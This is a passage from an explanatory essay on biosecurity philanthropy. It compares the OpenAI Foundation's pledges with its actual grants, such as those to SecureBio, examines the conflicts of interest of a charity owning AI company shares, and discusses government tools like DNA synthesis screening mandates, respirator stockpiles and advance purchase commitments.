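| Anthropic, AI Biosecurity Lab | Up to £100M | Credits, access and support | Announced October 2026 |

The £65 million figure comes from Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The table understates governments' contribution because it leaves out routine public health budgets, which pay for much of the monitoring and vaccination that any response would rely on.

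In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on biosecurity and expected to direct more than $100 million to it that year. It gave priority to protective equipment and clean air, safeguards such as DNA screening, policy work, and training. It was "much less likely" to fund metagenomic detection, although it had supported SecureBio for years. It lists grants to SecureBio, made under its former name, Open Philanthropy, of $4 million, $3.43 million and $570,000, or $8 million in all. The OpenAI Foundation's single grant is more than twice that total, and it supports work that Coefficient Giving was treating as a lower priority. This is fairly good evidence that the grant added to what others would have funded.

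### From $25 billion promised to money paid

Pledges, commitments and spending are easy to confuse in this field. A pledge is a public promise that may have no date or recipient. A commitment is a promise to a particular recipient or programme. Spending is money that has left the funder's account. The OpenAI Foundation has spent much less than it has pledged.

The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation, when the company became a public benefit corporation and the non-profit received 26% of the shares. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) put the stake at around $130 billion in March 2026. Entrevue's *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* estimated it at $250 billion in September, assuming that OpenAI lists on the stock market at about $1 trillion. Either figure makes the Foundation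 one of the richest charities in the world. To spend this wealth, however, it must first sell shares or borrow against them.

In October 2025 the Foundation pledged a combined $25 billion for health and AI resilience. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that December that the Foundation had not said how fast it would give the money away. In March 2026 the Foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year across health, jobs, resilience and community programmes. At $1 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the value of its stake in OpenAI, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil even if all the spending counted towards it.

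But $1 billion would be about 130 times what the Foundation paid out in 2024, which was $7.6 million according to Observer. In March the Foundation was hiring heads for its main programmes and looking for an executive director. A charity that tried to give away $10 billion with so few staff would probably waste much of it.

The Foundation has since announced sums under several programmes.

| Announced | Purpose | Sum | What the Foundation said |
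|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Life sciences, starting with Alzheimer's disease | $100M | First grants announced |
| By June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130M | "Working to finalize" grants |
| August 2026 | Common Health Coalition, starting with hepatitis C | $100M | Commitment |
| September 2026 | Public scientific data for health | More than $125M | "Supporting" grants |
| October 2026 | 163 community non-profits | $50M | Recipients selected |

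These add up to about $505 million, half of the plan for the year. The total leaves out some of the Foundation's other work, such as weather or crop forecasts for small farmers. It also leaves out the first community fund, which awarded local groups $40.5 million and then $9.5 million, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The second community fund pays for things like arts organisations and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Both funds may be worthwhile, but neither protects people from pathogens.

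Only the resilience programme is mainly about the risks of AI, and it has to cover four subjects. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme, and his *Resilience in the age of AI* lists the subjects as biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. For biology, he favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as early detection, protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. The critics' list of what companies neglect is similar.

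Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would soon publish details of the $130 million in grants. By October, none of the ten latest posts on the Foundation's news page listed them. The $17.2 million for SecureBio can be traced because SecureBio described it. That amount is less than 0.1% of the $25 billion pledge and, if it is part of the $130 million, about 13% of that sum.

An announcement also doesn't show that a recipient has been paid. Tax filings would, but in March 2026 the latest available were for 2024. If the delay stays the same, outsiders won't see the Foundation's total for 2026 until around the start of 2028. The Foundation could let them check much sooner by publishing a list of its grants with the amount paid so far on each.

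### Can a charity that owns the company be independent?

The OpenAI Foundation gets richer when OpenAI does. If it funded a test that found a serious danger in OpenAI's models, and the news lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion at the March valuation, more than it planned to give away in a year. Every director can work this out, so they would have a reason to want a gentler report even if nobody at OpenAI asked for one.

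The Foundation also shares people with OpenAI. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, which have almost the same members, and Zaremba came to the Foundation from the company. In September the Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Christiano, who argued with Critch in 2020 about which kinds of safety research mattered, knows the technical field far better than most charity directors do, but one expert can't remove the financial conflict.

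Critics worry that grants will make recipients less willing to criticise OpenAI. SecureBio, for example, tests models from OpenAI and its rivals, and it might criticise OpenAI less sharply in the hope of another grant. This could happen gradually, without anyone noticing. Critics also worry that OpenAI will use the Foundation's gifts as an excuse. Fortune (2026) reported the Foundation's March plans alongside lawsuits that blame chatbots for mental health crises and local anger about data centres' electricity use. A large gift to pandemic defence might relieve some of that pressure and let the company avoid changes that would reduce the danger more. A developer might even relax its own safeguards if it thought the world was better protected.

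SecureBio replies that the grant can be spent only on its detection work and doesn't limit what any part of the organisation can publish. A separate team, with its own leadership and budget, evaluates models. The best evidence for this reply is that the team published a critical assessment of GPT-5.5 while the grant application was pending. One case can't rule out a gradual loss of independence, but SecureBio had a good deal to lose at the time.

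Developers also commonly pay for evaluations of their own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. This is a more direct conflict of interest than a grant to a separate department. An organisation that refused the Foundation's money for wastewater monitoring but accepted the company's money for model tests would therefore still have the more direct conflict.

The worry about weaker safeguards seems small for now. Three-day warnings in a few cities, which come only after people have fallen ill, would not make a developer confident enough to let its model explain how to build a virus. The worry would be more serious if governments built the full system and companies began to cite it in their safety frameworks.

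How much the conflict of interest matters depends on what the money buys. It matters little for vaccines, masks and air filters, because trials can establish whether they protect people, and the results have little effect on OpenAI's share price. An early warning system is almost as safe to fund, although its operators might one day have to say that a particular company's model had helped an attacker. The conflict matters most for audits, which are useful only if the auditor is willing to report bad news about the companies. It is similarly serious for advocacy of stricter liability, because success would reduce the value of the donor's shares.

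Zaremba also wants the Foundation to support independent institutions that evaluate model safety, the recipients most exposed to the conflict of interest. The Foundation could reduce the problem by giving each institution several years' funding up front, so that evaluators could not lose their salaries over an unwelcome report. It could also let an outside body choose the recipients. The most thorough remedy would be to sell a large part of its OpenAI shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere. That would also help it respond to a disaster caused by AI, which might wipe out much of the shares' value just when the Foundation needed money.

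The same question applies to gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff, whose wealth is also largely in the company's shares. A grantee is less likely to offend many separate donors at once than to offend a single foundation, and donors who have sold their shares no longer lose money when Anthropic looks bad. But colleagues may share loyalties and views about which risks matter. SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic's models, so donations from Anthropic's employees need the same separation between departments. The conflict is weaker for other philanthropists whose shares in developers are a small part of their fortune.

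A dollar for audits and model tests is worth more when it comes from a donor without such shares. Coefficient Giving, for example, has invited proposals for an organisation that would regularly test whether a well-funded group could get round developers' safeguards. If the OpenAI Foundation paid for more of the vaccines, masks and detection, other donors could move their money to audits and tests like these.

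### What needs a government

Donors can pay for better screening software, but they can't make a DNA supplier use it. A legal duty to screen would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of screening in the invented example, because every supplier in the country would spend the $1.60 and customers couldn't save time by switching between them. Suppliers abroad could still undercut them, so the country would also have to control imports or persuade other countries to adopt the same rule.

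Neither the United States nor the European Union seems to have had a full legal duty of this kind in spring 2026, since Coefficient Giving then listed campaigns for "comprehensive, enforceable gene synthesis screening regulations" in both among the projects it might fund. Britain's October announcement tasked its new lab with detecting threats and developing medicines, but included no requirement for suppliers to screen orders. Such a requirement would cost the British government very little compared with £100 million for a laboratory.

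Stockpiles mostly need public money because they may sit unused for decades. Coefficient Giving has supported ProEquip, which works on storing respirators for people who run critical infrastructure. Coefficient Giving has also said it might fund campaigns for governments to buy reusable ones. If a reusable respirator hypothetically cost $30, equipping five million key workers would cost $150 million. A rich foundation could afford that once, but somebody also has to replace worn parts, keep track of who the key workers are and deliver the masks within days. That is easier for a government that already runs hospitals and emergency services.

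Governments can also promise to buy a medicine before anyone has developed it. Suppose a treatment for an unusual virus would cost $120 million to develop and had an even chance of working. Without an outbreak nobody would buy it, so a company would probably not develop it. If a government promised to buy 10 million courses at $40 each, and each cost $10 to make, success would bring in $300 million after production costs. An even chance of earning that is worth $150 million on average, enough to justify the attempt. The government would pay nothing if the treatment failed.

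The OpenAI Foundation can afford a promise of this size, including for diseases that mainly threaten countries with small health budgets. Regulators would still need to approve the treatment. The company developing it would also want to know that the money would be there in ten years, and a promise backed mainly by one AI company's shares is less reassuring than one backed by taxes.
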